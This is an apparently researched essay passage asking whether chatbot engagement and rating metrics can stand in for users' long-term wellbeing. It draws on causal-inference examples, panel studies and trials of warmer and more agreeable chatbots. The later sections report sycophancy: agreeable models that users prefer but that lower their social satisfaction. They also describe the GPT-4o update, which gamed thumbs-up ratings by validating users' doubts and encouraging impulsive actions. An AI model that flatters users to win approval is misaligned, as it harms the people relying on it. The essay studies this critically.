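Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, give a formula that doesn't require a linear model. It applies when researchers have A, S and Y for the same people and estimate the effect as though surrogacy held:

bias = −E[w(S, X) × d(S, X)]

Here d is the gap in average outcome between treated and control users with the same surrogates and recorded characteristics. The weight w is p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)), where p is the chance that a user with those surrogates and characteristics is in the treated arm, and q is the chance given the characteristics alone. In the table above, d is 1.67 for both heavy and light users, and w is (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96, so the bias is −1.6 points.

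Liu and colleagues also analysed a trial of HIV drugs with 2,139 patients, using the count of CD4 immune cells at week 20 as a surrogate for the count at week 96. Assuming surrogacy roughly halved the estimated effect, to 31 cells per cubic millimetre, and reduced the standard error from 9.2 to 3.9. So even an earlier measurement of the same outcome may be a poor surrogate. The lower estimate could be due to hidden differences between patients, or to the drugs continuing to work after week 20. Over a third of the week-96 counts were also missing.

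### Which traits could the firm record?

If the firm measures a trait before the trial, it can add it to X and compare people who are alike in that respect. Loneliness is an obvious candidate, if lonelier people do turn to chatbots more, and a short questionnaire would capture much of it. Imperfect measurement leaves some bias, however. In the first linear example, suppose the questionnaire captures 80% of the variation in loneliness. The slope on engagement becomes

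0.10 − 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.2 + 1) = +0.017

and the predicted effect is +0.003, which has the right sign but is only a sixth of the true size. If the questionnaire captured less than 75%, the sign would still be wrong.

Records of past use are easier to get, since the firm already has them. If past engagement is also U plus noise of variance 1, it explains half the variation in loneliness, and the predicted effect is −0.013. This removes a third of the original error, but the sign is still wrong.

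Attachment style is a lasting pattern in close relationships, such as constantly seeking reassurance or keeping people at a distance. Someone who needs a lot of reassurance might value a chatbot that always answers, and might also have a harder time with partners and friends over the next six months. Because attachment style changes slowly, the firm could measure it in advance. It would have to ask users, because message counts can't distinguish someone who wants reassurance from someone who needs help with a lot of spreadsheets.

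Free time is harder to interpret. A newly retired person and a newly unemployed one may both have free afternoons, but their wellbeing probably differs a good deal. Past use would reflect the free time but not the reason for it, so the firm would also need to ask users about work.

No pre-trial data can capture a crisis that begins during the trial. If someone's partner leaves in week two, they may talk to the chatbot every night and still be unhappy at six months. Crises should be equally common in both arms, but the index is still biased because similar crises among the observational users have already distorted the slope. At week four, the firm could ask both trial and observational users about events such as a bereavement, which the version is very unlikely to have caused. It should be more careful with loneliness at week four, because the warmer version may have changed it. The loneliness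 answer belongs in S, since X should contain only what was true before the trial.

### Why more engagement metrics can make things worse

A firm with a poor index may be tempted to add more measures like those it already has. Suppose it tracks messages, minutes, sessions and active days, and each equals 0.2A + U plus its own noise of variance 1. Suppose also that each unit of the average of these four measures raises wellbeing by 0.10, and that loneliness lowers wellbeing as before.

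Averaging cancels much of the noise, so loneliness now accounts for 80% of the variation in measured engagement instead of 50%. The slope becomes 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.30, and the index predicts an effect of −0.06, compared with −0.03 using one metric. The true effect is still +0.02.

The four metrics together measure loneliness better than any one of them. This is a problem because the warmer version also raises all four, so the extra chatting makes treated users look lonelier on the index. The index is better at predicting who will be unhappy, explaining about 11% of the variation in wellbeing, up from 4.5%. An analyst who judged it by its predictions for a held-out group of users would therefore think it had improved.

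A measurement that reflects loneliness but is unaffected by the chatbot version could help. Some of the proposed repairs use such proxies.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In their definition, the treatment raises the surrogate and the surrogate raises the outcome, yet the treatment lowers the outcome. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several of the formal criteria then in use. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) summarises the work of VanderWeele (2013), who showed that a positive association between surrogate and outcome doesn't guarantee that the treatment affects both in the same direction.

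In the example of people with stable lives, engagement is associated with better wellbeing but causes worse wellbeing, so the paradox disappears once the firm knows the true effect of engagement. The version described by Chen and colleagues is harder to rule out because, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out, it can occur even when the surrogate is known to improve the outcome on average.

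The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the trial of heart-rhythm drugs described earlier. When it began, nobody knew whether treating extra heartbeats with drugs reduced the risk of sudden death (*Preliminary report*, 1989). CAST enrolled people with at least six extra beats an hour and randomised those whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. After an average of ten months, 8.3% of patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo (Journal Watch, *Final report CAST study*, 1991).

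A hidden trait could explain part of this. Damaged heart muscle might cause both extra beats and sudden death, so suppressing the beats would leave the damage untouched. That would explain why the drugs failed to save lives, but not why more patients died on them. Either suppressing the beats is itself harmful or the drugs do harm in some other way. Deaths from heart problems other than abnormal rhythms were also higher on the drugs (17) than on placebo (5), which suggests some other harm that a count of extra beats would miss. The investigators could not identify the mechanism.

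Doctors can also apply such a reversal too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they have extended CAST's findings to heart conditions the trial did not study.

### Confounding, direct effects and differing effects

A chatbot firm could get a reversal because of confounding, as in the linear examples, and would then need to measure the trait or find another way to correct for it. A reversal could also come from a direct effect that bypasses S, like the lost time with friends in the earlier example, and the firm would then need another surrogate instead.

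A reversal can also arise because extra chatting affects people differently. Suppose 80% of users have plenty of company, and an extra hour of chatting a week raises their wellbeing by 1 point. The other 20% are isolated, and an extra hour lowers theirs by 3 points. Averaged over everyone, an extra hour is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points. Now suppose the warmer version adds six minutes a week for people with company and a full hour for isolated people. Average use rises by 0.28 hours, so multiplying the two averages gives a gain of about 0.06 points. The true effect is

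0.8 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 × (−3) = −0.52 points

The firm would make this mistake even if it had measured the value of an extra hour in a perfect experiment that assigned chatting time at random. To avoid it, the firm must know who is isolated and estimate the effects separately for isolated users and everyone else. Bibaut and colleagues describe a similar case in streaming. A change greatly increases viewing among loyal subscribers and slightly reduces it among those likely to cancel, so total viewing rises but more people may cancel.

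Even a correct average can hide harm to some users. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a case in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and the surrogate worsens nobody's outcome, yet the treatment harms some people directly. For example, a warmer chatbot might increase every user's chat time, the surrogate, without the extra time harming anyone, while the warmth itself leads a few users to stop calling their friends.

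## What can usage logs and surveys say about wellbeing months later?

The firm's usage logs contain messages, sessions and ratings, but no wellbeing scores, so to build an index the firm must survey users and link their answers to their use six months earlier. The logs also contain no users of the warmer version, because the firm hasn't released it. This matters if the new version produces combinations that are rare among logged users, such as chatting for four hours a day while feeling cheerful. The firm can find only a few such people, and something other than the warmer version led them to chat that much and feel cheerful.

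Researchers sometimes infer wellbeing from what people write instead of surveying them. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched users of AI companions with similar people and compared how the two groups' language changed. Users came to write more about emotions, grief and other people, but also expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The companions may have made users lonelier, or practising with a chatbot may have made them more willing to mention loneliness. Users may also have started using a companion because somebody had died. Comparing changes over time accounts for fixed differences between the groups, but not for a bereavement just before the first chat.

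### Who ends up in the data

A survey misses some users. Phang and colleagues' pop-up survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although the voice feature they were studying was at first available only on phones. People who had stopped using ChatGPT couldn't see the survey either.

Missing people can create a slope where there is none. Suppose half of heavy users and half of light users are doing well at six months, with a score of 70, and the rest are doing badly, with a score of 50. Both groups average 60. Among light users, 30% answer the survey whether or not they are doing well. Among heavy users, those doing badly still open the app every night and 40% of them answer, while many of those doing well have moved on and only 20% answer. The heavy users who answer then average

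(0.2 × 70 + 0.4 × 50) / 0.6 = 56.7

and heavy use appears to cost 3.3 points. The firm can't fix this by giving heavy users more weight, because the wrong heavy users answered.

Researchers outside the company that runs a chatbot don't have its logs, so they must ask people to donate their chat histories. People with intimate or embarrassing conversations have more reason to refuse, and those may be the conversations in which the chatbot's warmth matters most.

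### What OpenAI could see on its own platform

Phang and colleagues analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. A language model first checked each conversation for five broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If it found one, it checked for related signs from a list of 20, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Skipping this second step for conversations with none of the themes, such as most conversations about spreadsheets, reduced the computing required.

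The study compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice feature with "power users", who were among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Every emotional sign was more common in power users' conversations, and some were more than twice as common. Even among power users, most people showed most of the signs in less than 1% of their conversations, but a small group showed some of them in more than half. An average over all users could easily hide a large change in that group.

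The comparison of survey answers with conversations covered only about 400 people, all of them power users who mostly chatted in English. Those who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations. This suggests that the classifiers detect something users would recognise in themselves, but the firm couldn't use it to build an index. The 11 questions were mostly about ChatGPT, such as whether users would be upset to lose access. The closest to wellbeing was whether ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with other people, and no one answered the questions again months later.

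The same paper shows that a comparison in usage logs can be far from a causal effect. In a preliminary set of about 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs were between three and ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. They attribute the difference in the logs to people choosing voice when they want an emotional conversation.

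The trial randomly assigned participants to voice or text but let them decide how long to chat, and Fang and colleagues found that those who chatted longer fared worse. People who socialised less at the start also used ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. That correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use, well below the 4% that was enough to reverse the sign in the earlier linear example. But it probably understates the influence of hidden traits, because the trial measured only one aspect of people's social lives and paid everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day.

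### Following people for a year

A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether heavy chatbot use comes before loneliness or after it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. The study ran four surveys, four months apart, and 979 people completed them all, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Participants reported how emotionally isolated they had felt and how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship or advice on life decisions, since the last survey.

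People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the following survey. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but using them more did not significantly predict becoming less connected.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatting is unlikely to change. This seems plausible, but emotional isolation was measured with a single question, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) also found that results depend on the measure. Among 467 people who used AI socially, those with closer bonds to it felt much more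 cared for in that relationship, but closeness had little correlation with loneliness. They surveyed people only once, so the results can't show what happened later.

Folk and Dunn measured chatbot use, a later outcome, and earlier values of both, which is most of what an index needs. But their participants recalled four months of social use of any chatbot, while the firm's trial counts two weeks of messages to a single chatbot, so the two data sets would not have the same S. The firm would have to run a similar panel on its own users.

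*Living with AI Companions* (September 2026) comes closer because everyone in it used the same service, Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters and companions. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They scored intensity of use by combining time spent, the number of chatbots people felt able to confide in, and how far chatting had become part of their routine. The main model adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had been using chatbots.

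| One standard deviation more of | Difference in wellbeing at follow-up (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing at the start | +0.75 | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Intensity at the start | −0.03 | −0.13 to 0.06 |
| Intensity at follow-up | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.01 |

The −0.03 looks like the slope the firm wants, but the model holds intensity at follow-up constant. One way early use might affect later wellbeing is by becoming a habit, and an index has to include that route. People one standard deviation above average at the start were 0.42 above average a year later, so the full slope is

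−0.03 + 0.42 × (−0.08) = −0.06

If the warmer version raised intensity by 0.2 standard deviations, the predicted drop in wellbeing would be about 0.013 standard deviations, or a quarter of a point on a scale like the WHO-5 with a standard deviation of 20. Even if the only uncertainty were in the −0.03 estimate, the slope could be more than twice as steep, or slightly positive.

Even this small slope may not be an effect of chatting. The same survey measured intensity at follow-up and later wellbeing, so people could have used Character.AI more because they were having a bad spring. The finding that heavier users spent less time with other people in person has the same problem. To check the timing, the researchers simulated use at points between the two surveys. Heavier simulated use was still linked to lower wellbeing, but the link was weaker at points closer to the first survey. We'd expect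 this if low wellbeing leads to heavier use, but also if the effect of chatting wears off.

The study lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each extra standard deviation of intensity at the start and 27% lower for each extra standard deviation of wellbeing. The model includes both, so these losses don't bias its estimates by themselves. Bias would arise if people's lives changed during the year in ways that affected whether they returned. The researchers added a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and includes a term for it in the regression, but they acknowledge that it can't remove bias from unobserved differences.

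Another 108 people returned but had stopped using chatbots, so the main analysis counts their use as zero. Excluding them, as a firm that surveyed only its current users would, changes the coefficient on intensity at follow-up from −0.08 to −0.12, a difference that could be due to chance.

Of the panel studies, *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) best matches the firm's horizon. It followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT for advice were lonelier and had lower wellbeing, but changes over the six months showed no such link. The study suggests that the effect may be short-lived, but the same pattern would appear if lonely people simply asked for more advice. A slope estimated from a one-off survey could therefore mislead the firm.

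### Comparing people with themselves

Repeated surveys let an analyst compare people with themselves instead of with each other. The analyst subtracts each person's average use from their use at each survey, does the same for wellbeing, and then tests whether people feel worse than usual some months after chatting more than usual. Anything that stays the same all year cancels out, including attachment style, a lifelong tendency to loneliness and a habit of giving high marks on every scale.

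Factors that change over time don't cancel out. An illness in March may lead someone to chat more in April and feel worse in August. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events for this reason. Hedrih reports that people who had been through a breakup tended to feel less socially connected four months later, but didn't use chatbots more. Since a confounder has to affect both chatbot use and social connection, breakups probably don't explain the results. Depression that develops gradually still could, because it may not involve any event that a survey would cover.

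Returning to the first linear example, loneliness there turned a true slope of +0.10 into −0.15. Suppose 80% of the variation in loneliness is permanent and 20% comes and goes, while all the other variation in engagement is temporary. With many surveys, comparing people with themselves gives a slope of

0.10 − 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.2 + 1) = +0.017

which has the right sign but is much too small. Now suppose half of the other variation in engagement is permanent too, because some people are just chatty. Subtracting each person's average removes that harmless variation along with the permanent loneliness, and the slope becomes

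0.10 − 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = −0.043

The estimate has the wrong sign again. So in this example, comparing people with themselves over time is better than comparing them with each other, but whether it is good enough depends on how much of the remaining variation in use comes from temporary troubles.

A panel with only a few surveys has another problem if loneliness leads to heavier use, as Folk and Dunn found. If someone chats more in May because they felt isolated in January, their average use for the year partly reflects how they felt in January. Subtracting that average then brings the January feeling into a comparison that was meant to exclude it.

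### An index for thumbs-up ratings

None of these studies built a surrogate index. Researchers at Amazon did build one for a chatbot, but its outcome was users' ratings rather than their wellbeing. *From Metrics to Meaning* (Zhao, Patterson and colleagues) describes a chatbot that answers questions from a library of documents. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only about 3% of its answers, but a language model can score every answer on six qualities, such as whether the documents support it and whether it covers the whole question. The researchers used these scores as surrogates and learned from the rated answers how the scores relate to users' ratings.

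They then estimated the effect of a model update by comparing answers from February with answers from March.

| Questions | Estimate from users' ratings alone | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One topic the update targeted | −0.362 | −0.029 |
| All questions | +0.164 | −0.059 |

All four estimates are statistically significant, but for all questions together the two methods give opposite answers about whether the update helped. Zhao, Patterson and colleagues trust the index more, because people with strong reactions are more likely to leave a rating and the index covers answers that nobody rated. But the index was trained on those same ratings, so it is also biased if people who leave ratings react differently to a poor answer than people who don't.

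The update also wasn't randomised. The chatbot received 1,413 questions in February and 6,616 in March, so the users and their questions may have changed a good deal. Harder questions in March could have lowered the scores even if the update had no effect.

The paper defends surrogacy on the grounds that a new version affects ratings only by changing observable qualities of the answers, such as how well the documents support them. That is reasonable, but the six scores don't cover all of those qualities. None of them measures tone, so a warmer version that left all six unchanged would have a predicted effect of zero, even if people rated it higher.

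A chatbot firm could use this method to screen many designs before a trial, though for satisfaction rather than wellbeing. The researchers had a revised model answer old questions, scored the new answers and predicted a small improvement of 0.029 in ratings, without showing the answers to any users.

### When the model changes

An index for wellbeing at six months always describes an old chatbot, because a firm that surveys people today has to compare their answers with their use six months ago. At OpenAI's pace of about one personality update every ten weeks, the chatbot would have been updated at least twice since then. Users in the logs will also have switched versions during that time, but the firm wants to know what happens to people who get the warmer version and keep it. The surveys for *Living with AI Companions* ran from September 2024 to May 2026, and the researchers could not tell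 when Character.AI had changed its models or what difference the changes had made.

The effect of an hour of chatting on wellbeing can change with a new model. Suppose each extra hour a week with the old model lowers wellbeing by 1 point because it replaces time with friends. The next model suggests calling a friend more often, and an extra hour does no harm. If the warmer version of the new model adds half an hour a week, the estimate from the old model predicts a loss of 0.5 points when there is none. If the new model were more flattering instead, the same estimate might understate the harm.

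The slope can change even if chatting affects everyone exactly as before. Suppose a new model is much better at programming, so people use it heavily for work. Heavy use then says less about whether someone is lonely. In the first linear example, if the variance of the noise in engagement rises from 1 to 4, the slope in the logs goes from −0.15 to

0.10 − 0.5 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0

while the true effect of engagement is still +0.10. An analyst might conclude that the new model had made heavy use safer, when only the reasons for heavy use had changed.

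Users also take time to get used to a new feature. Phang and colleagues found slightly fewer emotional signs in conversations with ChatGPT's newer voice mode than with the older one, and suggest that people may not be used to it yet. The relation between chatbot use and wellbeing also seems to vary between groups of users. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which people who used AI companions had higher wellbeing, especially if they were lonely, and research elsewhere that found lower wellbeing among intensive users. If a new model attracts a different mix of people, the slope estimated from earlier users may not fit them.

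The firm could survey a fresh group of users every month and keep re-estimating the index. This would help it notice a change in the slope, but only after six months, when the first users of the new model had reported their wellbeing.

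## Do engagement and satisfaction move with wellbeing in randomised chatbot trials?

Randomised trials can test whether a design change that makes people rate a chatbot more highly also improves their wellbeing. They test this more directly than usage logs because the results don't depend on who chose to chat more. Buyse and colleagues made this kind of comparison for breast cancer drugs across 12 trials. Only a few chatbot trials have measured both ratings and wellbeing, and they lasted about a month at most, so their wellbeing scores are also short-term outcomes. These trials can still show whether ratings and wellbeing change together over a few weeks. If the two don't, a firm has less reason to expect ratings to predict wellbeing at six months.

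### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to what the firm has in mind. They recruited 2,028 British adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied how much it tried to form a relationship with the user. The warmest versions joked, expressed emotions and described supposed past experiences, while the coldest were formal and impersonal.

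They controlled this with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations. Adding the whole vector gave the warmest version and subtracting it gave the coldest. Adding half, subtracting half and leaving it out gave three levels in between. Steering is more complicated than putting an instruction in the system prompt, but it is harder for users to override. In simulated conversations where users asked for a different style halfway through, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

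The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy debates, and varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference. The table compares people who had either warm version with people who had either cold version.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.4 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
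| Likeable (0–100) | +5.4 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Mood after a conversation (points) | +2.5 | 1.37 to 3.69 |
| Emotional health after four weeks (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after four weeks (standard deviations) | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

People preferred the warm chatbots and felt slightly better just after talking to them, but a month of conversations with them did not detectably change their emotional or social health. The interval for emotional health is narrow enough to rule out an average gain or loss of more than about one point on a scale like the WHO-5 with a standard deviation of 20. It doesn't rule out effects as small as the 0.4-point gains and losses in the earlier linear examples.

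A firm would also usually make a smaller change than the one in the table. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama with 0.28 of the vector added. Appeal and attachment both peaked at around half the vector and were lower at the full vector, so a typical model could become a little more appealing as it gets warmer, until the extra warmth starts to put people off.

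The appeal of warmth also wore off. In the first conversation, people rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. At that rate, an A/B test covering the first ten sessions would find an average advantage of

11 − 4.5 × 0.36 = 9.4 points

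which is more than twice the advantage at the end of the month.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated from 0 to 100 how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and people with warm chatbots scored 6 points higher. Sadness rose in every group, especially in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and it rose faster with warmer versions. People also came to feel less understood by the chatbot over the month, and this feeling declined faster with warmer versions. Even so, people with warm chatbots ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

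Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it were rising or falling. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%, while 14% liked the chatbot more but became less sad to leave it. The other 23% liked it less but became sadder to leave it, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming.

This dependency profile was about four percentage points more common with warm chatbots than with cold ones. The number needed to harm was 23, meaning that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, we'd expect one more to fit the profile. The number fell to 11 when people who had a warm chatbot and emotional topics were compared with people who had a cold one and policy topics.

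"Harm" is a strong word here because the classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it includes someone whose liking fell by a point and whose sadness rose by a point. Liking for warm chatbots fell on average, which would put more people in this group even if warmth had no effect on attachment. The profile may be a useful early warning, but the trial doesn't show that people who fit it end up worse off.

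A second study gave another 1,506 people a single session with one of the same chatbots and surveyed them again about a month later. The session had no detectable effect on their health or on their interest in AI companionship. In both studies, people could spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot before it was shut down. After a month of conversations, 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. This is consistent with attachment needing more than one conversation to develop, but the comparison is only suggestive because the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

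### What an index of ratings would have forecast

Suppose a firm built an index from these ratings to predict emotional health at the end of the month. Nobody has estimated how the two are related among ordinary users, so assume that each extra point is associated with 0.01 standard deviations better emotional health.

| Surrogate | Effect of warmth on the surrogate | Forecast effect on emotional health |
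|---|---|---|
| Engagingness, first conversation | +11 | +0.11 |
| Engagingness, average over the month | +7.4 | +0.07 |
| Engagingness, last conversation | +4 | +0.04 |
| Helpfulness, average over the month | +0.2 | 0.00 |
| Trial result | | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |

The first two forecasts are too high, since both lie above the trial's interval. Halving the slope would lower the forecast from the first conversation to 0.055, which is still slightly too high. A forecast from an index based on sadness at parting could have been too low. If each extra point of sadness went with 0.01 standard deviations worse emotional health, the index would have forecast a loss of 0.06.

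So a firm could have forecast a gain, a loss or no change from the same trial, depending on which surrogate it picked. An index combining the surrogates might have come out near zero, but the firm would have had to estimate its weights from confounded observational data.

Liking and emotional health conflicted more clearly when the assigned topic varied. People assigned to emotional topics liked the chatbot more than people assigned to policy debates, by 3.9 points in the first session and 2.1 points on average over the month. But their emotional health was slightly worse at the end, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11), so an index that treated liking as a good sign would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Helpfulness ratings would have got it right, because people rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful.

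This is the closest the trial comes to a surrogate paradox, but the effect is small and may not mean that emotional conversations did harm. In a non-randomised comparison with people who had only one session, those who discussed emotional topics for a month were no worse off, while those who discussed policy were slightly better off.

These results don't test engagement metrics such as minutes or messages, because the researchers set how often and how long people chatted. A firm's users could choose to talk to a warmer chatbot for much longer, and the trial can't show how that would affect them. The closest measure of voluntary use was the decision to say goodbye, which was about equally common in the warm and cold groups overall.

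### Agreement and satisfaction with other people

Making a chatbot warmer can make it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users whether or not they are right. Kirk and colleagues found that their model's sycophancy score rose steadily with warmth, from 37% to 89% over a range of settings 1.5 times as wide as the trial's. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

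Ibrahim and colleagues kept the tone constant and varied only how the chatbot responded to users' views. In their three-week study, 1,364 American adults either had no chatbot or had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The conversations were about personal dilemmas in which the user might be doing something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because agreeing with the user could do harm, so the effects may be larger than in everyday use.

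People felt more understood by the agreeable chatbot than by the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew. They also found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. An index built on any of these measures would probably have predicted that their lives would improve. But the agreeable group's satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. General emotional wellbeing did not differ detectably between the groups.

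The difference in social satisfaction is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is large for a three-week change in chatbot style. It needs replication because the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory, and only one of their four primary outcomes differed between the agreeable and neutral groups. That outcome was people's preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the AI, which was 0.37 points weaker with the agreeable chatbot. The groups did not detectably differ in how understood they felt by others, in intellectual humility or in how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

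One possible explanation is that a chatbot that is always understanding raises people's standards for conversation. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the AI, but in the agreeable group the gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that this narrowing accounts for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. Because they randomised only the chatbot, the estimate assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both how understood people felt and how satisfied they were with their social lives. Someone having problems with their partner, for example, might feel less understood by people and less satisfied with their social life.

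The same team asked another 500 people to talk briefly to all three chatbots, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A firm relying on this kind of side-by-side preference test would have launched the version associated with lower social satisfaction.

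### When people choose how much to chat

The ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues allowed more variation in use, because its 981 participants could chat for longer than the required five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. After four weeks, they measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

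The paper's two abstracts give different impressions of the results. In the March 2025 version, voice chatbots initially seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, though the advantage shrank among heavy users, and the topic of conversation also seemed to matter. By October, Fang and colleagues had revised the paper as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. Its abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions and emphasises that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

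The most likely reason is that the comparison changed. The models behind the earlier claims about voice and topic held daily use constant, but people chose how much to use the chatbot after being assigned a version. Comparing people with equal use therefore brings back the collider problem, in which versions can seem to differ in their effect on wellbeing even if neither affects it. The revised abstract compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, which avoids this problem.

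A finding of "no significant effects" does not rule out modest effects. With about 330 people in each of the text and voice groups, a comparison between any two groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 standard deviations either way, before adjusting for people's starting scores.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is still only a correlation. People used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum, so the few who used it far more probably had their own reasons, such as a lonely month. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial doesn't account for loneliness that developed later.

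Two trials found correlations in the opposite direction. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who sent a companion chatbot more messages over a week had a larger fall in loneliness, but this exploratory result only just reached significance (p = 0.046). *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program* (Foran et al., 2024) tested a wellness chatbot called Zenny, which used a decision tree rather than a language model to lead people through self-help exercises on WhatsApp.

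Foran and colleagues randomly assigned 1,345 American adults to the chatbot Zenny or to links to free wellness websites. After about a month, WHO-5 wellbeing scores had risen by 5.9 points in the Zenny group and 5.6 points in the website group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Within the Zenny group, however, people who used the chatbot on about five more days (one standard deviation) improved by roughly 1.7 points more.

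In the Zenny group, five more active days predicted 1.7 points more improvement on the WHO-5. A firm with data only from that group could not tell whether a redesign that brought everyone back for five more days would produce the same gain, because people who stick with a self-help programme may be more motivated or hopeful than those who give up, and might have improved just as much with the websites. Active days also did not predict improvement on either of the trial's other two wellbeing scales, and total messages did not significantly predict improvement on the WHO-5.

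Satisfaction was more strongly linked to improvement, but mainly when people rated the programme at the end, in the same survey that asked about their wellbeing. People who felt better by then may well have given the programme some of the credit. The link was about half as strong for ratings people gave after individual exercises during the month, and it was not statistically significant.

The comparison between the two groups also has weaknesses. Only 375 of the 949 people assigned to Zenny ever used it, so a five-point benefit for users would raise the group's average by only two points. And just 42% of participants answered the final survey. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from using Zenny, but it shows that there can be a positive slope among users even when being offered the chatbot has no detectable benefit.

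More use was associated with feeling worse in the ChatGPT trial and with feeling better in the other two. The trials had different chatbots, outcomes and participants, and any of these could explain why the direction of the association differed. An index fitted to the relationship between use and wellbeing in one of these groups could easily give the wrong forecast for another.

### The GPT-4o update

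In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that had good metrics but had raised doubts among the company's testers. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training, the model learns to produce answers that score well on such signals. OpenAI later said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the combined changes had probably weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

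Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they didn't specifically flag sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's launch tests measured it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and finished releasing the update on 25 April. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, after finding that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

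The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the more agreeable version won its A/B tests because people came back more often, and that management approved it despite a warning from the team responsible for the model's behaviour. OpenAI's own account mentions usage patterns among the things it measures, but doesn't say that return visits were the deciding factor.

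Thumbs-up ratings were part of both the training and the test. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval, however it gets that approval. A thumbs-up for the old model might usually have meant that an answer solved someone's problem, while more of the new model's thumbs-ups might have meant that an answer told people what they wanted to hear. Comparability would then fail for a surrogate index, and a slope learned from the old ratings would overstate the benefit of the new ones.

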